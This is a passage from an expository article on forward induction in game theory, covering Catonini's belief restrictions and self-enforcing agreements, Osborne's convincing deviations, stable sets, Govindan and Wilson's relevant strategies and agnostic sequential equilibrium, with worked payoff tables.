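The finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma also has a single path, although its players move simultaneously. Suppose there are three periods, and both players get 0 in any period in which both defect. In the last period, a rational player defects at every history that their strategy allows. In the middle period, if a player's opponent has so far acted as the set allows, the player expects the opponent to defect in the last period whatever happens now, and therefore defects. So a player who cooperates in the first period can't expect any reward later. Always defecting would yield more in the first period and at least 0 afterwards, so both players defect throughout.

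This argument extends to any finite number of periods. In the section on the elimination procedure, a player who reasoned for only a few rounds could still cooperate in the middle period. With unlimited rounds of reasoning, however, conventions can affect only what players would do after an unexpected move.

When players observe all past moves, conventions can support the path of any pure-strategy subgame-perfect equilibrium, as they do with Out in the outside-option game. This can fail if some moves are hidden. For example, suppose player 1 in the game with up, middle and down makes a single choice among Out and those three options, and player 2 learns only whether it was Out. The tree now has no smaller subgame, so subgame perfection no longer requires player 2 to choose a best reply after entry. Out and right then form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, even though right is never a best reply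 after entry. No extensive-form best response set contains Out, because redrawing the tree does not change the beliefs that justify each strategy.

### Several opponents

With three or more players, an analyst also has to decide whether one opponent's surprising move should cast doubt on the other opponents. Battigalli and Friedenberg change the common-interest game by giving the third move to player 3, who receives the same payoff as the other two. Player 3 chooses whether everyone gets 0 or 3, so a rational player 3 chooses 3.

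Suppose player 2 strongly believes that player 1 is rational and, separately, that player 3 is rational. If player 1 continues, player 2 may have to give up the belief about player 1. But player 3 hasn't moved yet, so nothing contradicts the other belief. Player 2 still expects player 3 to choose 3, and continues. Player 1 foresees this and continues too, so everyone gets 3. This reasoning rules out a convention that player 1 expects player 2 to stop, because stopping would not be rational for player 2.

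Suppose player 2 strongly believes only the combined claim that players 1 and 3 are both rational. Under the same convention, player 1 contradicts this claim by continuing. Strong belief then no longer restricts what player 2 thinks about player 1 or player 3, so player 2 may expect player 3 to choose 0, and may stop. Player 1 therefore stops at the first move, and everyone gets 2.

Battigalli and Friedenberg argue that players who treat their opponents as independent should judge each one separately, so that learning something only about player 1 doesn't change what player 2 believes about player 3. Judging opponents together may be natural when players think their opponents' behaviour is connected. For instance, if players 1 and 3 learned the game from the same teacher, a strange move by player 1 might give player 2 a reason to worry about player 3.

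## When players expect a particular path of play

The convention that player 1 expects R can bring back Out because player 2 then never gets to move, so nothing contradicts the expectation.

People often share an expectation about the path of play, because they know how a game usually goes or have agreed on how to play it, but have no common view of what would happen if someone departed from that path. Adding this shared expectation never allows a path that forward induction alone rules out.

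### Restrictions that can only narrow the prediction

Catonini proves that, in finite games where players observe all past moves, a belief restriction Δ adds no paths to those that survive strong rationalizability if it restricts only beliefs about the paths that survive Δ-rationalizability. That is, whether Δ allows a belief must depend only on the probabilities the belief gives, at points along those paths, to opponents following each of them. So a restriction that brings back a path that strong rationalizability excludes must limit beliefs about moves off the surviving paths.

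An analyst usually can't check this condition in advance, because finding the surviving paths requires running the procedure. An exception is belief in a single path, where each player starts out certain that the others will follow the path and stays certain as long as everyone has kept to it. If the procedure removes the path, players can no longer hold this belief and no strategy survives. If the path remains, the condition holds. Belief in one path therefore either narrows the set of strongly rationalizable paths or is incompatible with forward induction. The 2020 version of Catonini's article extends the result to belief in a probability distribution over end points.

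Suppose both players in the outside-option game expect Out. Player 2 has no move on this path, so the expectation doesn't restrict player 1's beliefs about player 2. The usual elimination then leads player 1 to enter, so player 2 can't remain certain of Out, and no path survives the procedure. To support Out, the players also need a shared view of what would follow entry. If they instead expect entry followed by (T, L), that is the only path that survives.

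Belief in a path can still change what players would do off it. Catonini shows this with a game in which Ann chooses N or S while Bob chooses W or E:

| | W | E |
|---|---|---|
| N | 2, 2 | second stage |
| S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If they choose N and E, they play a second stage:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| M | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

The next table shows which plans the players drop without any restriction, and which they drop if both expect the path (N, W).

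| Round | No restriction | Both expect (N, W) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann: N then D | Ann: S; N then D. Bob: E then L; E then C |
| 2 | Bob: E then R | Ann: N then U. Bob: E then R |
| 3 | Ann: N then M | |
| 4 | Bob: E then C | |
| Plans left | Ann: S; N then U. Bob: W; E then L | Ann: N then M. Bob: W |

Without a restriction, the players rule out second-stage choices step by step. Ann never plays D because it always gives her 0. R gives Bob a positive payoff only against D, M gives Ann one only against R, and C gives Bob one only against M, so R, M and C are ruled out in that order.

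If Ann and Bob both expect (N, W), Bob gives up a payoff of 2 by choosing E. Only (D, R) would then give him more, a payoff of 3, so Ann infers from E that Bob will play R, and her best reply is M. Bob knows that Ann won't play D, so he chooses W.

The path (N, W) is one of several that survive without the restriction, as the theorem requires. But Ann's only surviving plan under the restriction, N then M, is eliminated by unrestricted forward induction, so none of her strategies survives both with and without the restriction.

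### Why departures cannot break the result

Catonini's proof has to deal with such differences off the path. Suppose that a path that survives when players believe in it, such as (N, W), did not survive without the restriction. Players can still hold the beliefs that made them willing to follow the path, so it could fail only because some player, say Bob, now prefers to leave it whatever he expects Ann to do next.

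Ann did not expect Bob to leave the expected path, so after he does, she may form any belief that fits the strategies he still has and choose any reply that such a belief justifies. Bob's departure must therefore be profitable against all these replies. Catonini continues the elimination from the point where Bob leaves and finds a nonempty set of ways for both players to continue, each a best reply to beliefs about the others.

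The restriction doesn't limit beliefs after a departure from the path, so the same continuations would also have survived under the restriction. Bob would then have found it profitable to leave the path in that case too, which contradicts the assumption that the players kept to it. This argument is direct when only one stage of the game remains. For longer games, Catonini uses induction on the number of remaining stages.

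Restricting players' initial beliefs about each other's private information can also only narrow the set of predicted paths, but can change replies off those paths. *Monotonicity and Robust Implementation Under Forward‐Induction Reasoning* illustrates this with a game in which a sender of type x, y or z chooses message ℓ or r, and a receiver who doesn't know the type then responds. The table lists the sender's payoff first.

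| Sender's type | ℓ, then a | ℓ, then b | r, then c | r, then d | r, then e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| y | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
| z | 3, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

Without a restriction, type x never sends r. The receiver therefore never responds to r with e, which makes r unprofitable for type y. Only type z could still send r, so the receiver would respond to r with c, and type z then prefers ℓ. So every type sends ℓ, and the receiver may respond with a or b.

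Now suppose the receiver is certain at the start that the sender is of type z. A receiver who expects ℓ responds to it with a, while one who is certain of r plans to respond to r with c. Type z therefore does better with ℓ against every plan the receiver might have, and drops r before type y does. If the receiver observes r anyway, they attribute it to type y and respond with d. The predicted path narrows to ℓ followed by a, although the receiver's planned response to r changes from c to d.

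### Which belief players give up first

When a player makes a move that would be irrational under the expected beliefs, Δ-rationalizability has the others stop believing that this player is rational. They could instead keep believing that the player is rational and conclude that the player never held the expected beliefs. Catonini (2017), in *Rationalizability and Epistemic Priority Orderings*, calls this a choice of epistemic priority, meaning which beliefs players keep longest.

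In his example, Ann can offer a bribe to Bob, a public officer.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann offers no bribe | 0 | 0 |
| Bob reports the bribe | −2 | 0 |
| Bob accepts, then Ann goes to a prosecutor | −1 | −3 |
| Bob accepts, then Ann carries out her plan | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the restriction is that Ann is certain Bob would report her. If she is rational, she offers nothing. If she offers a bribe anyway, and Bob still thinks she expected him to report her, he has to conclude that she is irrational. He may then fear that she will go to the prosecutor, so he reports the bribe, as she expected. Δ-rationalizability therefore predicts no bribe.

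If Bob still thinks Ann is rational, he concludes that she didn't expect him to report her. A rational Ann would carry out her plan after he accepts, so he accepts. Ann can work this out, so she can't be certain that he will report her. The restriction contradicts the players' reasoning, so no strategy survives.

Catonini's selective rationalizability follows this second line of reasoning. It runs strong rationalizability to the end without the restriction, then continues the elimination using only the beliefs that Δ allows. Players strongly believe in the survivors of every earlier round, including the unrestricted rounds. They therefore give up belief in the restriction before giving up belief in an opponent's rationality.

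Which order makes sense depends on where the expectation came from. If everyone takes it for granted that public officers are incorruptible, a bribe might well look irrational, but if Bob merely said that he would report any bribe, it is easier to suppose that Ann didn't believe him. Similarly, in the outside-option game, a deeply held convention that player 1 expects R can support Out. But if player 2 only announces R beforehand, player 2 will take entry as a sign that player 1 did not believe the announcement, and will play L.

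The choice of priority can also mean that selective rationalizability gives a prediction where Δ-rationalizability gives none. Catonini reports another case in which both give predictions, but these have nothing in common.

Catonini proves, however, that both procedures always predict the same paths when players believe in a single path. In the game with N, S, W and E, selective rationalizability starts from the plans in the unrestricted column. Belief in (N, W) then leaves Bob with W and Ann with N then U. Ann's plan under Δ-rationalizability was N then M, but both procedures predict the path (N, W). So an analyst who assumes only that players expect a certain path doesn't have to decide which belief the players would give up first.

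### Agreements without a court

Players can agree before a game on how to play, but often no court will enforce the agreement. Catonini (2021), in *Self-enforcing Agreements and Forward Induction Reasoning*, uses forward induction to examine when such agreements work. Because the agreement is only talk, he assumes that players who see someone break it doubt that this person believed in the agreement before they doubt that the person is rational.

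An agreement specifies the plans each player promises to follow. It can leave some choices open and can include promises about what players will do if they break their first promise. It is credible if, when players believe in it, selective rationalizability leaves each player at least one strategy. A credible agreement is self-enforcing if every path the surviving strategies can produce complies with it.

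Catonini shows how far this can depart from subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the first stage of his example, Ann again chooses N or S, and Bob chooses W or E:

| | W | E |
|---|---|---|
| N | 3, 3 | second stage |
| S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The second stage after N and E is:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| D | 0, 6 | 3, 5 |

The second stage has only one equilibrium, in which both players choose each option with probability 1/2. The expected payoffs are 1.5 for Ann and 3.5 for Bob. If Bob expects this equilibrium, he prefers playing E to getting 3 at (N, W), and Ann then prefers S. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium therefore leads to (S, E), where each player gets 2, although both would be better off at (N, W).

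Suppose they agree on (N, W) and Ann adds that she will play U if Bob chooses E. Bob could then get at most 2 from E, so he keeps to the agreement if he believes her. Carrying out the threat can be rational for Ann. If Bob chose E, she would conclude that he didn't believe her threat. He may have expected D and be about to play L to get 6, and U is her best reply to L. Bob can therefore believe the threat, and the agreement is self-enforcing.

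The threat doesn't require Ann and Bob to predict each other correctly after he deviates. If Bob expected U in the second stage, he would play R, and Ann would then prefer D. But if Bob were rational and expected U, he would never have chosen E. Subgame-perfect equilibrium requires players to coordinate again after a deviation, whereas under forward induction Ann can treat the deviation as evidence that coordination has failed.

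If Ann and Bob agree only on the path (N, W), without discussing what happens after E, the agreement is credible but not self-enforcing, because Bob may hope for D and choose E. An agreement on the path (S, E) needs no explicit threat. Ann would choose N only if she hoped to get 3 from D and R, so Bob would expect D and reply with L. That would leave her with 0, so she keeps to S.

According to Catonini, a self-enforcing agreement in a two-player game can secure a particular path exactly when that path results from a Nash equilibrium in which the players' plans survive strong rationalizability and each player would do strictly worse by leaving the path. In the outside-option game, entry followed by (T, L) meets these conditions. Out does not, because it relies on R, which strong rationalizability removes. Self-enforcing agreements can produce some paths that no subgame-perfect equilibrium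 allows, and may be unable to produce some that a subgame-perfect equilibrium does allow.

With more players, an agreement may work only if some of them stay silent. In another of Catonini's examples, a weapons producer can start a conflict between two countries, and a superpower can intervene at a cost. Intervention benefits the superpower only if one country arms and the other stays peaceful. If the countries expect intervention, each wants to match the other's choice, but announcing matching plans would remove the superpower's reason to intervene. If they say nothing, the superpower can reasonably expect their choices to differ, so its threat to intervene is credible and deters the weapons producer.

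### Threatening a new competitor

Catonini applies the theory to a market where firm 1 already operates and firm 2 must pay a cost to enter. Buyers are spread evenly along a line of length 48, with a firm at each end. For the prices that matter, each firm's sales equal 24 plus its rival's price minus its own.

If firm 2 enters, both firms simultaneously choose a price and one of two technologies. The first technology costs 48 per unit, and the second has a fixed cost but no cost per unit. A firm that expects its rival's price to be below 48 does best with the first technology and a price of 36 plus half the expected price. If it expects a price above 48, it does best with the second technology and a price of 12 plus half the expected price.

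The market after entry has three equilibria. In the first, firm 1 charges 40 and firm 2 charges 56. In the second, the firms swap prices, and in the third, both randomize. Before subtracting the entry cost, firm 2 earns 64 in the first equilibrium, 448 in the second and 144 in the third. It can still earn 36 if firm 1 charges 36, the lowest price that is ever rational. The effect of a threat by firm 1 depends on how the entry cost compares with these profits.

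| Entry cost | Subgame-perfect equilibrium | Forward induction with a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 144 to 448 | Firm 2 may enter or stay out | Firm 2 enters |
| 64 to 144 | Firm 2 may enter or stay out | Firm 1 can keep firm 2 out |
| 36 to 64 | Firm 2 enters | Firm 1 can keep firm 2 out |

When the entry cost is high, entry reveals a lot about firm 2's plans, as in the outside-option game. If the cost is 292, entering pays only if firm 2 expects firm 1 to charge at least 52. Firm 2 would then use the fixed-cost technology and charge between 38 and 42. Firm 1's best reply is a price between 55 and 57, so its threat to charge 40 isn't credible, and firm 2 enters.

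At a cost of about 72, entry pays if firm 1's expected price is at least 41. Firm 2 could then plan to charge 36 to 42 with the fixed-cost technology, or at least 56.5 with the other technology. Firm 1 can therefore have beliefs that justify charging 40, so its threat to do so is credible. But an agreement that also required firm 2 to charge 56 after entering would fail, because 56 makes sense only if firm 2 expects firm 1 to charge 40, and with that expectation it would not have entered.

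Firm 1 doesn't even need to name a price. Suppose it announces only that it will use the fixed-cost technology:

1. Firm 2 now expects a price between 36 and 42. It would enter only if it expected at least 41, and would then charge between 56.5 and 57.
2. Firm 1 anticipates this, so its best price after entry is between 40.25 and 40.5.
3. This is below 41, so firm 2 stays out.

Catonini notes that a firm might prefer this kind of announcement because stating future prices can be illegal.

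When entry costs less than 64, firm 2 would make a profit in every equilibrium after entry. Firm 1 can still deter entry by threatening a price lower than in any equilibrium without randomization. If entry costs 49, a price of 37 is enough. That price is firm 1's best reply if it expects firm 2 to charge 50 on average, which is possible because firm 1 doesn't know whether firm 2 will charge a high or a low price.

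This last threat seems the least secure of the three results. If the firms could keep adjusting their prices, they might settle into an equilibrium that makes entry worthwhile. Catonini replies that impatient firms wouldn't care about this, and that if the firms are patient, firm 2 might switch technology to try to disrupt the adjustment, so firm 1 would remain uncertain.

The results also depend on epistemic priority. If firm 1 gave up its belief in firm 2's rationality before its belief in the agreement, it could also deter entry at the high cost. It could then treat entry as irrational and expect firm 2 to charge a high price, which would justify a low price of its own.

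### Deviations by someone who trusted the path

A player who breaks an agreement may have doubted the threat but trusted the others to follow the agreed path. If everyone interprets deviations in this way, fewer agreements work. Catonini shows this with a game that Ann and Bob play twice:

| | Bob works | Bob free-rides |
|---|---|---|
| Ann works | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Ann free-rides | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

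Ann and Bob agree that only Bob works in the first period and only Ann works in the second, so each gets 4 in total. Suppose Ann breaks the agreement by working in the first period. Under the usual assumptions, Bob may think that she expected him to free-ride. He can then expect her to work again, so he free-rides as agreed. Ann gains nothing by deviating, so the agreement is self-enforcing.

But suppose Bob thinks that Ann trusted him to work in the first period. She has given up 1 by working, and can end up with more than 4 only if she free-rides in the second period while he works. Bob therefore expects her to free-ride, and his best reply is to work. Ann foresees this and breaks the agreement to get 5, so the agreement is no longer credible.

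Osborne (1990), in *Signaling, Forward Induction, and Stability in Finitely Repeated Games*, had already studied similar deviations. In his main example, two players play this game twice:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Playing (T, L) in both periods is a subgame-perfect equilibrium and gives each player a total of 2. If player 1 plays B in the first period instead, player 1 gets 0 in that period and can end up with more than 2 only if (B, R) follows. Player 2 therefore infers that player 1 will play B again, and plays R. Player 1 ends up with 3 instead of 2, and so gains by deviating.

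Osborne says that a convincing deviation upsets a path if it meets two conditions. First, only one continuation can leave the deviator at least as well off as the original path, and it leaves the deviator better off. Second, the other player does better by following this continuation than by leaving it, whatever happens afterwards. In a repeated game, he checks the first condition with the inequalities

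v(d) + v(c) + (n − 1)v(b) < P < v(d) + n × v(b).

P is the deviator's payoff on the original path from the deviation period onwards, and v(d) is the payoff in that period after deviating. There are n periods left, and b and c are the deviator's best and second-best outcomes in a single period. The right-hand inequality means that the deviator gains if every later period yields b, and the left-hand one means that the deviator doesn't gain if even one later period yields less than b. In the example, the inequalities are 0 + 1 < 2 < 0 + 3.

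Osborne proves that such paths fail Kohlberg and Mertens's test of strategic stability. It follows that, however many times his example is repeated, a stable path consisting only of (T, L) and (B, R) can include (T, L) at most once. The average payoff on such a path therefore approaches 3 as the game gets longer.

Catonini (2015), in *Online Appendix of "Non-binding agreements and forward induction reasoning"*, reaches a similar conclusion from players' beliefs. He proves that an agreement on a path is not credible if a convincing deviation upsets that path. In the first round of elimination, the potential deviator drops every plan that deviates without then aiming for the profitable continuation. In the second, the other player drops every plan that wouldn't go along with that continuation. The deviator then leaves the path, so the other player can no longer believe it will be followed,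 and no strategy survives.

In Osborne's example, strong rationalizability without a restriction on beliefs removes nothing, so playing (T, L) twice is a strongly rationalizable path. The path is ruled out only when the players share the expectation that (T, L) will be played in both periods. Player 2 can then interpret a deviation to B, because player 2 knows what player 1 gave up by playing it.

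The meaning of a deviation is often less clear than this. Suppose two players play the battle of the sexes from the outside-option game twice and expect (B, R) both times. Player 1 can upset this path by playing T first, since only (T, L) in the second period would make up for the loss. But suppose they play three times and expect (B, R), (B, R) and then (T, L), which pays player 1 a total of 5. If player 1 plays T in the first period, only (T, L) in both remaining periods would pay more. Player 2 understands this but may still play R in the second period, because doing so might signal that player 2 will play R again. (B, R) in the last period would then pay player 2 3, while going along with player 1 would pay a total of 2 over the two periods. Osborne shows that this path is stable.

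When players have more than two options per period, several continuations may make the same deviation profitable, so the other player can't tell which one the deviator intends. Osborne concludes that players find it hard to signal clearly without a language. Letting them publicly burn some of their payoff can help, because a larger sacrifice leaves fewer continuations that could justify it.

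## Forward induction as a test of equilibria

Osborne's test of repeated-game paths belongs to a programme older than the theory of strong belief. Game theorists in this programme start from an equilibrium that all the players expect, then ask whether the players would still follow it if they interpreted deviations as purposeful.

Players can be rational without expecting the same equilibrium. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, list ways players might come to share that expectation, such as advice from game theorists or a non-binding agreement before the game. They also report Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger's result that if each of two players knows the game, knows that both are rational and knows what the other expects, their expectations form a Nash equilibrium. Strong rationalizability doesn't require players to know what others expect.

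### Stable sets

Kohlberg and Mertens tested equilibria against small mistakes of every kind. In a perturbed version of a game, each player must play every strategy with at least some small probability. A closed set of equilibria is stable if every perturbed version with small enough probabilities has an equilibrium close to the set, and no smaller closed set within it has this property.

In the outside-option game, the set of equilibria in which player 1 takes Out and player 2 plans L with a probability of at most 2/3 isn't stable. It fails under a perturbation that sets the minimum probability of entering and playing T at four times that of entering and playing B. Player 1 never wants to enter and play B, so does so only as often as the perturbation requires. After entry, T therefore has a probability of at least 4/5. Player 2 prefers L whenever that probability is above 3/4, and player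 1 then prefers entering to Out, so the perturbed game has no equilibrium close to Out. Entry followed by (T, L) is stable, because each player would strictly lose by changing strategy.

Stable sets also have a more general property that captures forward induction. If an analyst deletes a strategy that is not a best reply to any equilibrium in a stable set, the set still contains a stable set of the smaller game. Entering and playing B is never a best reply to an equilibrium with Out, so the analyst can delete it. As the first section showed, player 2 then has no reason to threaten R, so the equilibria with Out contain no stable set of the smaller game.

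Hillas and Kohlberg use another game to explain why the solution has to be a set. Player 1 can take a sure 1 or enter a second stage, where player 1 chooses M or B and player 2 chooses L or R. Player 1 wins 2 from player 2 if the choices are M and L or B and R, and loses 2 otherwise. Backward induction has player 2 choose L with probability 1/2, which makes the second stage worth 0 to player 1, so player 1 takes the sure 1. If the second stage also has an option that gives player 1 the sure 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise plays M, backward induction has player 2 choose L with probability 5/12. But this option adds nothing new, because player 1 could already toss a coin at the start to decide between taking the sure 1 and entering to play M. A solution that doesn't depend on such details of presentation therefore has to allow more than one strategy for player 2 in the second stage, which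 is never reached.

Kohlberg and Mertens knew that their original definition of a stable set had flaws. In an example by Faruk Gul, a stable set leads to a different outcome from the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Mertens later repaired the definition using topology.

### Van Damme's condition

In 1989, van Damme argued that stability misses part of what forward induction suggests. He considered typical two-player games in which one player chooses between an outside option and a further game. If only one equilibrium of the further game gives that player more than the outside option, he thought the only plausible outcome was entry followed by that equilibrium. Stability gives this answer in the outside-option game, but not in van Damme's example:

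| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Enter, then U | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |
| Enter, then D | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

After entry, (U, L) gives player 1 a payoff of 3, while the other two equilibria involve randomizing and give player 1 1.5. Van Damme's condition therefore selects entry and (U, L). But some stable sets lead to Out. In one of them, player 2 plans to play L with probability between 1/3 and 2/3, and C otherwise. For player 1, entering and playing U is as good as Out when the probability of L is 2/3, and entering and playing D is as good as Out when it is 1/3. Both strategies are therefore best replies to some equilibrium in the set, so the deletion property removes neither.

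Hillas and Kohlberg defend stability here. Player 1 may stay out because they are unsure whether player 2 will play L or C, and player 2 has no compelling reason to read entry as a sign of U. Strong rationalizability supports this defense. It removes nothing in this game, since U is a best reply to L, D is a best reply to C, and each of player 2's choices is best for some probability of U. Van Damme's condition gives a sharper answer because it assumes that the players will coordinate on an equilibrium after entry, which is a strong assumption when player 2 didn't expect player 1 to enter.

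### Relevant strategies

In an early draft that *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) quotes, Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson wrote that the literature had no formal definition of forward induction. The published version, Govindan and Wilson (2009), *On Forward Induction*, supplies one. It uses information sets, which are groups of points in the tree that the player moving there cannot tell apart. An outcome gives the probability of reaching each end point. The definition has three parts:

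- A weakly sequential equilibrium combines strategies with beliefs, at every information set, about how play got there. The beliefs must be a limit of those that Bayes' rule gives when players make every move with positive probability and their strategies approach the equilibrium. Each player's strategy must be optimal, given these beliefs, at every information set that the strategy does not itself rule out.
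- A strategy is relevant for an outcome if, in some weakly sequential equilibrium with that outcome, it is an optimal reply at every information set it does not rule out.
- An outcome satisfies forward induction if it results from a weakly sequential equilibrium with one further property. At every information set that relevant strategies can reach, the player who moves there gives positive probability only to opponents' relevant strategies.

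The better-known sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, also requires optimal moves at information sets that a player's own strategy rules out. Man, following Philip Reny, interprets those moves as opponents' predictions of what the player would do after deviating from that strategy. Forward induction restricts these predictions.

For the outcome Out, entering and playing T is relevant because it also earns 2 when player 2 plans to play L with probability 2/3. Entering and playing B is never relevant. After entry, player 2 must therefore expect T and play L. This makes player 1 enter, so Out fails the test.

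The test has to consider every equilibrium that leads to Out. If player 2 plans to play R for certain, entering and playing T earns 0, so an analyst who looked only at that equilibrium would find no relevant strategy that explains entry. Considering them all fits Man's view, from the first section, that a deviator knows the path but may be unsure what would happen off it.

In *Strong Forward Induction*, Zheng (2017) objects that the definition can let a player think a dominated strategy more likely than one that dominates it. Man modifies the definition, arguing that the answer should be the same for every game tree with the same payoff table.

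Man's forward induction equilibrium is therefore defined on the payoff table. It requires players to think relevant strategies infinitely more likely than irrelevant ones. Without this requirement, Out can remain an equilibrium outcome when players make small mistakes. If player 1 plays T by mistake three times as often as B, player 2 is indifferent between L and R and may choose L with probability 2/3, which makes Out a best reply for player 1. If player 2 must think T infinitely more likely than B, L is player 2's only best reply, and Out is no longer an equilibrium outcome.

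Man stresses that making a strategy extremely unlikely differs from deleting it, because opponents still guard against unlikely strategies. Forward induction equilibria therefore may not survive if irrelevant strategies are deleted in an arbitrary order, although they do survive if all of them are deleted at once. These equilibria exist in all finite games with typical payoffs and perfect recall, meaning that players remember what they knew and did.

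### Forward induction from backward induction

Hillas and Kohlberg noticed that backward induction often gives the forward-induction answer once an analyst can redraw the game. Their example works with the payoffs used here. Suppose that player 1, after rejecting Out, can choose T, B or a lottery X, which gives the payoffs from Out with probability 3/4 and leads to T with probability 1/4. Player 2 cannot tell which of the three player 1 chose.

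| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| X | 2.25, 1.75 | 1.5, 1.5 |

X gives player 1 nothing new, since player 1 could have randomized between Out and T from the start. But after player 1 turns down Out, X always does better than B. Without B, player 2 prefers L, and player 1's best reply is T. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is now entry followed by (T, L). The threat of R was credible in the original tree because B was a sensible choice once player 1 had entered. X makes most of the value of Out available after entry, so B is no longer sensible there.

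The 2009 theorem in Wilson and Govindan's *On Forward Induction* covers two-player games with generic payoffs, meaning payoffs without special coincidences. In these games, an outcome satisfies forward induction if it results from a sequential equilibrium in every game that has the same payoff table once redundant strategies are removed. Wilson and Govindan wrote an earlier version of the paper to examine Hillas and Kohlberg's conjecture that this holds in general.

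The earlier version uses quasi-perfect equilibrium, a form of sequential equilibrium that also excludes weakly dominated ways of continuing from any point in the game. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) uses it too, and notes that quasi-perfect and sequential equilibria coincide when payoffs are generic.

Given the theorem, someone who accepts backward induction but not forward induction must hold that redundant strategies can matter, and there is a case for this view. Clark, Fudenberg and He (2022), in *Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models*, point out that people who learn from experience may get different feedback from two trees with the same payoff table. They find that learning models don't support selecting equilibria by the table alone. A player 2 who regards entry as a slip may also see a real difference between a player 1 who can no longer take Out and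 one who can still choose X.

### When the two inductions disagree

Kohlberg's game with competing signals, from the section on the elimination procedure, is an example. First player 2 and then player 1 can stop the game and take 2, leaving the other with 0. If both continue, they play a battle of the sexes in which (T, L) gives payoffs of (4, 1) and (B, R) gives (1, 4).

The part of the game that starts with player 1's move is itself an outside-option game. When this part is considered alone, forward induction predicts that player 1 continues and that (T, L) follows. Backward induction requires the same prediction when this part belongs to the larger game. But a player 1 who asks why player 2 gave up a payoff of 2 will expect R and stop, and no equilibrium can include both responses.

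Bicchieri and Schulte reply that a move is a credible signal only if repeated elimination leaves some plan that includes both the move and the later choices it signals. Neither player's signal meets this condition, because the elimination described earlier removes every plan to continue.

Govindan and Wilson's definition leads to a similar conclusion. Because player 1 never plays B after turning down a payoff of 2, player 2 can earn at most 1 by continuing in any equilibrium where player 2 stops at once. No plan to continue is relevant, so player 1 may expect either L or R under the test. The two inductions differ only in the reply to a move that player 2 doesn't make.

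Man accepts that a forward induction equilibrium can violate backward induction, but proves that every game with generic payoffs has at least one outcome that satisfies both forward and backward induction.

Backward induction can also give different answers for games that should have the same solution under invariance. Hillas and Kohlberg describe a game by Mertens with perfect information, tied payoffs and only one subgame-perfect equilibrium. After two redundant mixtures of existing strategies are added, the game still has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, but it follows a different path.

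### Agreement in place of rounds of reasoning

Players need much less reasoning if they start from an equilibrium. Strong rationalizability takes five rounds to solve the money-burning game in which player 1 can burn 1 unit, while Govindan and Wilson's test identifies the relevant strategies only once for each equilibrium outcome.

Suppose the players expect player 1 to keep the unit and (B, R) to follow, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1. Burning and playing T is relevant because it would also earn 1 if player 2 replied to burning with L with probability 2/3. Burning and playing B is not relevant because it earns at most 0. Player 2 must therefore expect T after burning and reply with L. Burning then earns player 1 2 instead of 1, so the equilibrium fails the test. The same argument rules out the randomized equilibrium, which gives player 1 only 3/4.

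Now suppose they expect player 1 to burn the unit and get 2 from (T, L). Keeping the unit and playing T is relevant, but keeping it and playing B is not, since that earns at most 1. Player 2 must therefore reply with L if player 1 keeps the unit, so player 1 would do better to keep it and get 3. The only equilibrium that passes the test is the one in which player 1 keeps the unit and the players then choose (T, L). Strong rationalizability derives the payoff player 1 can count on step by step, whereas this test takes it directly from the expected equilibrium.

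Man allows the test to be repeated. After the first round, an analyst can find the strategies that are best replies to the surviving equilibria alone, then test again, requiring players to think these strategies far more likely than the other relevant ones. Each round assumes that the players share a more detailed plan, and Man doesn't claim that this is always reasonable.

A deviator who knows the equilibrium outcome also expects opponents to respond rationally. In Reny's game, continuing can't earn player 1 more than 2 if player 2 chooses rationally, so no plan to continue is relevant and the test doesn't restrict how player 2 explains a decision to continue. Under strong rationalizability, player 2 instead concludes that player 1 expected an irrational choice. In earlier concepts by Andrew McLennan and Reny, a deviator knows only that the players are in some equilibrium, not which one.

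Catonini connects the two approaches by giving players two theories about each other, one about the equilibrium path and a stronger one about the full equilibrium strategies. After a deviation, players give up the stronger theory first and keep the weaker one for as long as they can. With these priorities, selective rationalizability is closely connected to strategic stability.

### Requiring a choice to suit every belief

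Sequential equilibrium lets an analyst choose a convenient belief for a player who has just been surprised. Milchtaich (2026), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, objects that this belief may be arbitrary when other beliefs are equally reasonable. In an agnostic sequential equilibrium, a player's choice must be optimal under every belief that fits the equilibrium. A belief fits if it explains the surprise with a set of deviations that would be insufficient if any were removed. Milchtaich proves that a combination of strategies meets this requirement exactly when it is a sequential equilibrium with every belief system that small mistakes could produce.

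The definition gives different answers for different trees of the outside-option game. Suppose player 1 first decides whether to enter and then chooses between T and B. Player 1 plans to stay out, but to play B after entering. The simplest explanation of entry is a single slip, after which player 1 plays B as planned. R is the best reply to B, so Out survives. If player 1 instead makes one choice among Out, T and B, then T and B are equally simple deviations, and neither L nor R is a best reply to both, so Out fails.

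Preferring explanations with fewer deviations can therefore favour the mistake reading simply because of how someone drew the tree. Milchtaich acknowledges that this principle is crude because it ignores payoffs, and proposes refining it to account for deviators' interests. A belief can be discarded if it implies that a player used a strictly dominated strategy and another belief does not. This excludes B in both trees, and Out fails in both.

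Some games have no agnostic sequential equilibrium. If Out gave player 1 a payoff of 4 and player 1 made a single choice, Out would be the only rational move, but no reply to entry would suit both possible explanations for it. Milchtaich handles such games by allowing sets of strategy combinations that leave these replies unspecified. The prediction is then only that player 1 takes Out.

### Historical equilibrium

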